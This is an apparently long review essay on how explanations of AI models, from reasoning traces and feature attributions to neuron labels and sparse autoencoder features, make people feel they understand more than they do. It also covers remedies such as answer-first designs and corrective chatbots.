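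Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Spending longer on a question did not help, and neither did experience with AI. Participants' ratings of how well they expected to do were not reliably related to their scores (correlation −0.09). On 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right on only 10, so readers can agree on how a model reasoned and still be wrong.

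However, the test measured something narrower than understanding of the reasoning. In a problem about sheep, most participants thought a calculation depended on the sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. That was a sensible choice, but a later sentence repeated the fact, so deleting the earlier one made no difference. Deletion shows whether the model needed a sentence when everything else was still there, which is different from whether it used the sentence. Participants also predicted changes to the next sentence, not to the final answer. The low scores are therefore good evidence that people cannot predict the effects of small edits to the reasoning, but weaker evidence that they misread its overall argument.

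The score also depended on which model wrote the reasoning. Participants were right 38% of the time about DeepSeek-R1 but only 21% of the time, which is below chance, about Qwen 3. Perhaps DeepSeek-R1's sentences depend on one another in ways that people find more natural, or the questions about it may have happened to be easier. Levy and colleagues used only these two models and one kind of problem, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

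People do not necessarily find raw reasoning easy to follow. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports four user studies, each with a different kind of text. Participants rated DeepSeek-R1's unedited reasoning as less interpretable than both summaries and post-hoc explanations of it on every measure. These ratings concern only how the text reads. A summary might leave out a sentence like "Okay, let's see" even when that sentence matters.

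### Judging a model by a few of its answers

Most users judge a chatbot by its answers, without asking it to explain itself. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how far people generalise from one answer to others. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and logic puzzles.

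For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used its predictions to choose more of the pairs. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. For example, people who saw a model correctly answer a simple question about colours would learn little about whether it could answer a hard chemistry question, but seeing it fail would lower their expectations.

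The researchers then compared these expectations with the actual answers of eight models. If *b* is a person's estimate that the model will be right, as a number from 0 to 1, the score for each question is

*b* if the model is right, and α × (1 − *b*) if it is wrong

The value of α sets how much a mistake matters. An α of 1 suits someone who would use the model whenever they think it is more likely than not to be right, while an α of 99 suits someone who would use it only if at least 99% sure it is right. The researchers rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1. With α at 1, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, at 0.569, while the other models scored between 0.466 and 0.528. With α at 99, GPT-4 came last, at 0.379, and the others scored between 0.381 and 0.392.

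Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. People see a model answer a question well and then expect too much of it elsewhere. In one example, Llama 2 70B worked out how saving changes with income but failed a line of basic arithmetic. In another, it tracked which positions players had swapped in a football match, then got an almost identical question wrong. In both cases, a person who could do the first task could almost certainly do the second, so the inference would be reasonable for a human.

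The high-stakes result is less certain than the low-stakes result. The high-stakes scores differ by about 0.01, and the researchers calculated them from 500 pairs of questions. BERT supplied the people's estimates, so nobody judged GPT-4 or any other named model. It is clearer that GPT-4 lost its lead than that it fell to last place. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier. Each participant saw only one answer before revising their estimate, whereas someone who uses a model every day sees hundreds, including some of its mistakes, and may learn where it tends to fail.

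## Why the feeling outruns the ability, and what corrects it

The causes Rozenblit and Keil give for the illusion of explanatory depth, such as thinking you know how something works because you can see its parts, apply to any mechanism. Explanations of AI models add further causes, because someone has chosen what to show and readers often can't tell how much was left out.

### Filling in what the explanation leaves out

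Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice what an explanation omits. Their 200 participants were in Britain, and most knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models used measurements such as glucose and body mass index to predict whether someone was at high risk of a chronic disease. Half the participants saw explanations of a decision tree, a flowchart of questions about the measurements, and half saw explanations of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and turns the total into a probability. Neither model is a neural network. The researchers chose simple models so that every explanation would be perfectly faithful and inaccurate explanations could not be the cause of any misreading.

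Each participant saw four explanations: a bar chart of how much the model relied on each measurement overall, a map of how one person's result would change if two measurements changed, a counterfactual, and the model itself, drawn or written out in full. For each one, participants marked two statements as true, false or impossible to infer, but the explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart showed how heavily the model relied on insulin, but not whether more insulin would raise or lower the predicted risk.

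When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. When it did not, they did best with the counterfactual, but only 39% recognised that they could not tell, little better than the 33% expected from guessing among three options. Participants who were good at reading what the explanations showed were not reliably better at noticing what was missing.

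Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 72 on the statements they could settle and 67 on those they could not. Read as percentages, these ratings give a calibration gap of about 8 points for the first kind of statement and more than 27 for the second. With the bar chart and the model itself, people who wrongly marked the unsettled statement true or false were more confident than those who realised they could not tell. The other two explanations showed no reliable difference.

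A less interesting explanation for that result is that unsure people choose "cannot infer" because it sounds like "don't know". Xuan and colleagues found that the least confident participants chose it only slightly more often than average, 1.95 times in eight answers compared with 1.88. But this compares different people, so each person may still have chosen it on the questions they found hardest.

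The researchers conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also the most misleading. People rated the bar chart and the map easier to understand than the counterfactual, and noticed their limits less often. But people rated the model itself hard to understand, and still read too much into it about as often as they did with the bar chart and the map. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on how well people did with counterfactuals.

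Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without machine learning training to find out how they fill gaps in explanations. A small neural network scored applicants for a higher credit card limit, using six facts about each. The participants studied three explanations of the score of one applicant, Alex: a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one fact changed and the others stayed the same. They answered four questions about each explanation, some of which could not be answered from it.

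Participants usually assumed something about how the explanation worked and reasoned from that, rather than concluding that an answer was missing. Seven of the nine thought the facts that the counterfactual changed were the most important reasons for Alex's current score. All nine ranked the facts by the steepness or shape of their curves. A steep curve for on-time payments shows that a change in Alex's payment record would move the score a lot, but not how much the record contributed to the score Alex already had. The researchers call such explanations "leaky", after a term for software that is meant to hide its inner details but that people sometimes can't use correctly without knowing them.

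### Stretching one case to the whole model

All nine people also assumed that Alex's curves applied to other applicants, and used them when asked to predict a second applicant's score. Participants in the loan study by Chromik and colleagues similarly turned a few shaded rows into general rules.

This is a natural mistake, because predicting a new case from an old one requires generalising. If a model adds up a fixed score for each fact, the curve for a given fact has the same slope for every applicant. When facts interact, as they can in a neural network, a curve that rises for Alex may fall for someone else. Alex's curves do not show which kind of model produced them. It was reasonable for participants to guess that the pattern would carry over, but they treated the guess as something they had read off the chart.

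### Checking the explanation against one's own judgement

People can also judge an explanation by whether it resembles how they would decide. This is easy because they know their own reasons, but it doesn't show whether the explanation matches how the model works.

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, tested this with an image classifier. Participants judged its accuracy partly by whether its explanations made sense to a human, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. When the explanations made little sense, participants significantly underestimated its accuracy. The experiment is indirect evidence about felt understanding, because it measured only beliefs about accuracy. Similarly, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* found almost no relation between how plausible a language model's explanations were and how well they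 predicted its other answers.

However, a plausible explanation does not always win people over. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues showed people an AI's predictions and asked them whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some also received plausible but unfaithful explanations, which the study called "bogus". Participants tended to follow their own intuitions, and fewer of those given bogus explanations followed the AI. People usually have opinions about songs, which may make them harder to sway than when they judge a stranger's credit.

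### Responding to the presence of an explanation

In a 1970s experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a library photocopier. When the favour was small, 60% of people agreed to a request with no reason, 94% agreed when the asker said they were in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

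Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea on a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw explanations with some content, such as that the app calculated her calorie needs from her age, weight and height. The other ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

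Afterwards, two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data and reached its results. Eight of the ten with empty explanations agreed, as did six of the ten with real ones. The gap between two and eight would seldom arise by chance, but the gap between eight and six easily could. The explanations also affected choices. The app recommended salad for lunch, and four people in each group with explanations chose it, while nobody without an explanation did.

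The app had no working algorithm, the experiment included no prediction test, and the real explanations were rather thin. The experiment therefore shows that an empty sentence can produce felt understanding, but not that people gain as little from a good explanation. Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. This would be most useful for studies that rely on ratings, because the mere presence of some text could raise ratings above those given without an explanation.

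Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos offer a reason for this response in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People generally avoid the effort of examining every explanation, so they form a rough opinion of how competent the AI is and use that to decide whether to follow its advice. They then take an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains.

### Why effort can feel like failure

Each of these causes can make people feel that they understand more than they do, but people can also feel that they understand less than they do. The clearest evidence of this comes from *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019), which studied 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard.

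The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups for two classes, one on static equilibrium and one on fluids. Each student had a lecture on one topic and an active class on the other. For each topic, both formats used the same slides and handouts. In the lecture, the instructor solved example problems as fluently as possible while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried the problems in small groups and then received the same solutions. At the end of each class, students rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and took a twelve-question test written by someone who had not seen the course materials.

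Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. They overestimated how much the lecture had taught them relative to the active class, so choosing between the two by feeling would have led them to the less effective one.

Deslauriers and colleagues think that students took the effort of the active class as a sign of poor learning and the smoothness of the lecture as a sign of good learning. In follow-up interviews reported in The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, students complained that the active classes felt "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their errors. These complaints fit the researchers' explanation, although a class can be both disjointed and effective.

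Other students do not always react this way. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey in which 77% of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. But *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports a randomised trial in which students felt they learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that these students, who already had a degree and a year of medical school, may have been better at judging their own learning, or that the material made the difference.

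If ease works the same way for explanations of models, a smooth paragraph or tidy chart will raise felt understanding more than it should, and an explanation that takes effort will raise it less than it should. Two results are consistent with this. Schuff and colleagues found that people felt better able to predict with heatmaps than with bar charts of the same scores, with no reliable difference in accuracy. Xuan and colleagues' participants found counterfactuals harder than the bar chart or the map, and over-interpreted them least. Neither study deliberately varied effort, so this remains a conjecture about explanations.

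### Writing an explanation and getting a score

A remedy might weaken people's feeling of understanding, improve their ability to predict what the network does, or both. Weakening the feeling alone may keep people studying, but it doesn't make them better at predicting.

In the loan study, writing an explanation lowered the ratings of nearly half of the supervised participants. Everyone who took the prediction test had written an explanation first, so the study can't show whether writing also improved predictions. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, 2025) compared people who did a writing task with people who didn't, though the subject was physics and not a model. Trainee primary school teachers in Germany watched a seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy. Then 88 of them had 30 minutes to apply its ideas in writing to a car driving uphill and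 a wind turbine powering a lamp, while another 96 did no task.

The writers' ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.60 to 3.30 on a five-point scale. On a separate test of the concept, they got 49% of the questions right, and those who had only watched the video got 50%. So writing lowered the feeling of understanding without raising the ability. The fall in the ratings is a little uncertain, because the researchers changed some of the statements between the two ratings. For example, "the video was easy to understand" became a statement about the task, which was presumably harder.

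The writers' beliefs correlated more strongly with their test results (0.36, compared with 0.21 for the others). Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer take this as a sign that writing made people's self-assessments more accurate, but with groups of this size the difference could easily be chance. If it is, the task may simply have made everyone more modest. The same suspicion arose in the Waterloo thesis, where people who had explained one device lost confidence about others.

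Seeing their scores also lowered participants' ratings in the loan study, but the researchers did not test them again, so whether they learned from their mistakes is unknown. Feedback on single answers seems less effective. Baer and colleagues gave it throughout the practice round, and many people shown badly displaced heatmaps still felt that they understood.

### Committing to an answer first

Doctors sometimes use checklists or deliberate pauses to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues adapted this idea for people making decisions with an AI's help. They showed 199 crowd workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, suggested replacements and estimated the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour.

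Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a note when the AI was unsure. Others had to make a decision before seeing the suggestion and could then change it, had to click to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. These three designs reduced over-reliance, or accepting the AI's wrong suggestions, but participants still followed bad advice in some cases when they would have done better alone. People found the most effective designs hardest to use, and liked and trusted them least, as Deslauriers and colleagues' results might suggest. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking the most.

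Buçinca and colleagues measured how people used the AI, not whether they could predict it or felt they understood it. Someone who knows about carbohydrates can resist a wrong suggestion without knowing anything about the AI. The experiment is therefore evidence that committing to an answer first protects against bad advice, but it does not show whether doing so changes felt understanding or predictive success.

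### Talking to the explanation

A single explanation leaves questions open, so one remedy is to let people ask more. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested this in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* with 306 people who judged ten loan applicants with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. Everyone made an initial decision alone before seeing the advice. One group then saw only the advice, while another could also explore five kinds of explanation in a dashboard. Two more groups got the same explanations by choosing questions in a scripted conversation. In one of these groups, the conversation also brought up the participant's own reasons. The last group could type any question to an agent built on GPT-4, which picked suitable explanations and described them.

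| What participants had | Kept their own answer when they were right and the model was wrong | Switched when they were wrong and the model was right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Scripted conversation | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Scripted conversation using their own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4 agent | 11% | 48% | 63% |

People with explanations gave up right answers far more often than people with advice alone, and those who used the GPT-4 agent did so most often. The explanations made participants more willing to switch answers without helping them tell good advice from bad. Only the scripted conversation clearly made them more willing to accept correct advice, and final accuracy did not differ reliably. The agent's users spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for people with advice alone,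 so haste does not explain their results.

Ratings of understanding did not differ reliably between the dashboard and the scripted conversations. The researchers also compared the three facts people gave as reasons for their decisions with the facts that most influenced the model. The match was significantly worse for users of the agent, the most fluent version, than for the other groups with explanations. This is a rough measure of understanding, because a person may know what drives the model and still decide on other grounds. As far as the study can show, conversation did not reliably lower the feeling of understanding or raise the ability.

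He and colleagues suspect that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth and that better conversation strengthened it. That is plausible, but they did not measure the illusion directly, because they did not ask participants to explain the model and then rate their understanding again. The participants may instead have found the agent persuasive.

### Correcting a misreading

Xuan and colleagues' interviews help to explain why extra explanations help so little. The nine participants answered questions about each of three explanations of Alex's score, then saw all three together in a dashboard that contained every answer they needed. Most kept to the explanation they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already thought. One had wrongly ranked the facts by their curves, found that the feature attribution seemed to match, and took this as proof that the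 curves could be read that way. A chatbot that answered each question with the right kind of explanation did not reliably help either, because it never explained why people's earlier reading was wrong.

The researchers therefore built a chatbot called Explanation Navigator, which checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer each question. If it can't, the chatbot tells the user why and supplies one that can. The design follows research on teaching, which has found that students give up a misconception more readily when a text states the mistake, explains it and offers a replacement.

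The online test of the system had 316 participants and used the neural network that scored credit applicants. Each participant saw either feature attributions or curves. Some had no chatbot, some had a version that only pointed out what the explanation could not show, and some had the full system. Participants with a chatbot asked it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, with an explanation for each applicant but no chatbot. For six of the ten questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

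| Share of unanswerable questions that people recognised | No chatbot | Limits pointed out | Limits pointed out and another explanation supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Participants also did better on the questions that the explanation did answer. With feature attributions, accuracy on these questions rose from 67.6% without a chatbot to 80.4% with the full system, and with curves it rose by 13.4 points. If spending the session hearing that an explanation could not answer their question had only taught participants to choose "cannot tell", they should have done worse on these questions.

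The chatbot has the best evidence of improving an ability of all these remedies. It did not reduce felt understanding, as far as the researchers measured it, since people rated the explanations about as easy to understand with the chatbot as without it. A person can reasonably find a chart easy to read and also know what it leaves out, so the unchanged ratings are not a failure.

But it improved participants' knowledge of what an explanation can show, which is narrower than predictive success. Every test applicant came with an explanation of their own score, so a participant could answer all ten questions correctly by reading the explanations carefully and still be unable to predict the score of an applicant without one.

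## Researchers' descriptions of single neurons and internal features

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks also write explanations. The simplest kind is a label, such as "this neuron detects days of the week". A *neuron* is one unit in a layer, and it outputs a single number, its *activation*. Researchers say that a neuron fires when its activation is high. A label describes when the neuron fires, so a researcher can test it as one would test a lender's understanding of a loan model, by using it to predict new cases.

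### From the strongest examples to a label

A researcher usually labels a neuron by running a large amount of text through the network and reading the passages where the neuron's activation was highest. If these passages all mention weekdays, "weekdays" seems like the obvious label.

Networks have too many neurons for people to label by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. They ran 60,000 short excerpts through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, gave GPT-4 the five that activated it most, or one in 12,000. Labels based on such extreme examples can be misleading, because a neuron that fires hardest on mentions of weekdays may also fire moderately on thousands of unrelated passages.

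Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call *polysemanticity*. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) criticises the common practice of giving each neuron one description and reports that descriptions became more accurate when a neuron could have several.

Having other people check the labels may not catch these errors. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, studies that ask crowd workers to judge labels typically show them only the inputs that activated the neuron most. This is the same kind of evidence that suggested the label, so a label can seem right to everyone who checks it and still be wrong about most of what the neuron does.

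### One neuron, several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), an early warning about describing single neurons, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in the last layer could seem to represent one simple concept when they read the sentences from one dataset that activated it most strongly. The concept changed when they used another dataset. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, gives the average as 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

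Part of the reason seems to be that BERT's activity differs between datasets, enough that a simple classifier could use it to tell which dataset a sentence came from. A neuron's highest activations may therefore come from quite different groups of sentences in each dataset, and a researcher who reads only one group will see a theme that partly reflects the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to test their ideas about a neuron on several datasets.

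*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that make one particular next word more likely are less prone to this illusion, because they should behave similarly in any context. The researchers also used a deliberately varied collection of text, and each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two parts of it. This is a weaker check than using four separate datasets, and they acknowledge that a neuron could still reach its maximum only in certain kinds of text. They did not study how the neurons behaved below their maximum.

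### Predicting a neuron's activity from its label

Bills and colleagues tested 307,200 labels by how well each one predicted its neuron's activations. They gave GPT-4 a label and some text, without the activations, and had it estimate how strongly the neuron would fire on each word or piece of a word. The label's score is the correlation between these estimates and the real activations. This is forward simulation of a single neuron rather than the whole model, with a language model making the predictions a person would usually make.

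Most labels scored poorly, with an average of 0.15 according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data. The score is a correlation, and its square is the share of the variation in a neuron's activity that the estimates account for, so a label scoring 0.15 accounts for about 2%. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* counts about 5,200 neurons, under 2% of the total, whose labels accounted for more than half of the variation. OpenAI's summary of the work reports more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and describes most of these as "not very interesting". Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models.

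Labels written by people scored higher than GPT-4's, but their scores were also low. Bills and colleagues say that contractors wrote the human labels, so this comparison does not show how well a specialist would do after studying one neuron for a week. Still, if neither people nor GPT-4 could write good labels, the main difficulty may be the neurons themselves. OpenAI suggests that some respond to many distinct concepts, or to a concept for which people have no word. More capable language models may write better labels today, but not for neurons that have no short, true description.

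Later methods made this kind of scoring much cheaper. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) replaces estimates of every activation with yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a passage contains what the label describes. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. The group also found that language models' labels resembled those written by people.

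### Errors in high-scoring labels

A score of 0.8 sounds like good evidence that a label is right. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 randomly chosen GPT-4 labels that had scored at least that much. For each label, they had a language model list twenty words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for other words that made the neuron fire and checked whether the label covered them. They then calculated two shares:

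precision = cases the label covers where the neuron fires ÷ all cases the label covers

recall = cases the label covers where the neuron fires ÷ all cases where the neuron fires

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. So the neurons did not fire in about a third of the cases where their labels implied they would, and the labels did not cover about half of the cases where the neurons did fire. The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. One labelled "color-related words" fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

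The recall figure may somewhat understate the labels' accuracy. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI claimed only that high-scoring labels account for most of a neuron's strongest activity. A label can correctly describe a neuron's strong responses and miss its weak ones. That does not explain the low precision, because a neuron that does not fire on "Thursday" at any threshold does not detect days of the week. The labels were still informative. When the researchers paired them with randomly chosen neurons, a combined measure of precision and recall fell from 0.56 to 0.

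Huang and colleagues use an imaginary neuron to explain how such labels could score so well. The neuron fires only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". In the eight-word excerpt "She moved in 2000 and left in 2001", someone who believed the label would guess an activation of, say, 10 for both years and 0 for every other word. If the true activation is 10 for "2000" and 0 for the rest, the correlation between the guesses and the true activations is 0.65, so this excerpt would expose the error. In an excerpt that contains "2000" but not "2001", guessing the same way would give a correlation of 1.

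The outcome therefore depends on whether "2001" ever comes up. Each score used ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. The first five contain "2000", because that is what excites the neuron. If *p* is the share of all excerpts that contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", this chance is about 0.5%. The wrong label would almost always get a perfect score, although half of what it covers is wrong. Testing a label on held-out text is therefore not enough. The test also needs cases that the label covers but the strongest examples do not, just as a test of a loan model needs applicants on whom the true rule and its plausible rivals disagree.

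Labels are also vague, which makes them hard to prove wrong. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to". One reader might take a label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" to include pasta, while another might include only mozzarella and tomato sauce. Both can feel that they understand the neuron yet make different predictions.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether labels identify neurons that affect the model's answers. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. If a neuron carries the year that the model uses, replacing its activation with the value it had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They made such swaps in groups of neurons whose labels mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels changed the answers about as often as choosing them at random.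 Choosing neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words worked much better, so the activations contained useful information that the labels lacked. Changing a single neuron was not enough on any task they tested.

A label can perfectly predict when a neuron fires without explaining what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences.

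### Predicting which image will excite a unit

The experiments on labels did not record how sure the labellers were, so their results can't be used to check whether confidence matched accuracy. Experiments on image networks measured both. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) studied units in Inception V1, a network that classifies photographs. They showed people pictures that strongly excited a unit, then asked which of two new photographs would excite it more. Participants did not have to describe what the pictures had in common.

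Some participants saw real photographs as examples. Others saw *feature visualisations*, artificial pictures that a computer adjusts step by step to make the unit's activation as high as possible. Researchers often publish these pictures, many of them striking, to show what a unit detects. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualisations, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 92% of the time with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Both experts and lay people did better with photographs. When participants saw one example picture instead of several, accuracy fell to 65% for artificial pictures and 73% for photographs.

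Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs, so confidence and accuracy were both higher for the same kind of picture. This fits the earlier studies in which ratings tracked accuracy when an explanation contained usable information. However, the result only compares two kinds of picture, so it does not show that the most confident participants were the most accurate, or that people were surer of the answers they got right.

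The test was also easy, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range. A person could succeed by noticing which photograph looked more like the examples. That is predictive success, but only at the same extremes that misled the labellers of GPT-2 XL. The test leaves out the large middle range where most photographs fall.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used this kind of test to study whether better networks are easier to understand. They collected more than 130,000 answers from people about 767 units in nine image networks. Units were no easier to predict in larger networks or in networks trained on more images. None of the modern networks had units that were easier to predict than those of GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), which was almost a decade old, and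 units in the newest networks seemed to be harder to predict. The study covers single units in image networks, so it does not rule out that some other way of dividing up a network's activity would become easier to understand as networks grow.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Researchers have looked for better things to label than neurons. A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them, an idea called *superposition*. If so, a single neuron is the wrong place to look. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It learns a long list of patterns of activity, called features, and must rebuild the first network's activity by adding together only a few of them at a time:

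activity ≈ strength₁ × pattern₁ + strength₂ × pattern₂ + …

where most of the strengths are zero for any given word. In one typical set-up, the activity is a list of 2,304 numbers and the autoencoder has 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active at once. Each feature is a candidate internal feature. Researchers label it in the same way as a neuron, from the passages where it is strongest.

Such labels often look convincing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the labels would look just as convincing if the language model had learned nothing. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the normal model and on versions with random weights, none of which can write a sensible sentence. One version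 was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread.

The researchers then had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, label 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a label, Llama read passages with certain words marked and used the label to judge whether the feature had fired on those words. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement. The scores for the trained and random models were close together, and both were much higher than for a control that should have scored at chance. In this control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, so the same word looked different each time it appeared.

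The control, a network with random weights, helps to explain the result. It still receives real text, and a given word always enters it as the same list of numbers. The random weights scramble that list consistently, so the network's activity still carries traces of which word it has read, and an autoencoder can pick them out. In the untrained 6.9-billion-weight model, the examples that activated one feature most strongly all contained the word "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches, training equipment or shoes. A label like "the word 'trainers'" would be correct and would predict the feature well, but it would describe only the text the network read, since the network had learned nothing.

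Some of the labels were not correct even in that limited way. For one feature of a model with random weights, the strongest examples were about Starkville in Mississippi, a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions and the comic-book hero Tony Stark. The examples share only the string "Stark", but the label described people or entities with authority over something. A person who skimmed the label would have no reason to suspect that the model could not represent authority.

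A finding supports a claim only to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. By that standard, a high average score for labels is weak evidence that a network has learned the concepts they name, because a network that has learned no concepts gets nearly the same score. The score is still good evidence for the narrower claim that many of the labels predict when their features fire. Some researchers would reply that a sufficiently striking structure is itself evidence, but that argument applies to particular features, not averages.

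Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders find something in trained networks, and some of their evidence suggests that they do. Features of the random models mostly fired on one word or a handful of words in every layer, while features of the trained models fired on a wider range of words in later layers. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, only the trained version had features that fired on many different words and also had labels that predicted them well. The average score does not show this difference. A label that covers many different words and passes a fair prediction test is therefore better evidence than a label for a single word.

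Scores also rose with model size in both trained and random models, so the rise may not mean that larger models have clearer concepts. Heap and colleagues suspect that larger autoencoders have more specific features, which are easier to label.

Judging by eye is no safer than using the scores. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) examined *attention*, the part of a language model that determines how much it draws on each earlier word. Many researchers display attention as lines between words. When the researchers shuffled the words' internal representations or added noise, the pictures still looked as if they showed linguistic relations. In the paper's other main experiment, they predicted the properties of things, such as what a dog is or does, from a model's internal representation of the word. Replacing the correct categories with random ones barely lowered the prediction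 score, from 0.25 to 0.23. The paper also states that scrambling all the properties left scores nearly as high, but the scores it reports fell from 0.25 to 0.10 on one dataset and from 0.74 to 0.30 on another.

### Randomising the autoencoder

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model, but Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept a trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. This addresses a different question, whether good labels show that the autoencoder has found the model's own features. An autoencoder has an *encoder*, which determines when each feature fires, and a *decoder*, which holds the pattern each feature adds to the rebuilt activity. In the main comparison, the researchers gave the decoder random patterns and let training move them only a limited distance.

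GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features of each autoencoder and used the labels to judge whether each of 100 passages would make the feature fire. It was right 90% of the time for the normal autoencoder and 88% for the restricted one. The researchers also used each autoencoder's features to try to change which country the model would say a city was in without altering other facts, such as the city's language. The restricted autoencoder scored 0.73 and the normal one 0.72. So the two also performed about equally at changing a model's output, which Huang and colleagues treated as a stricter test than prediction.

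The result is less damaging to labels than it first appears, partly because the restricted patterns could still turn by up to 37 degrees from where they started, which left room for learning. More importantly, training did not restrict the encoder, and the encoder determines when a feature fires, which is all a label describes. When the researchers fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of features had labels that were right more than 70% of the time. The labels' accuracy therefore depended on whether the autoencoder had learned when each feature should fire, but hardly at all on whether it had learned what each feature adds to the model's activity.

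To check directly whether autoencoders find the right features, Korznikov and colleagues needed artificial data, for which they chose the 3,200 true features. In the more realistic of their two set-ups, four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all among the most frequent, while the fourth recovered 43%.

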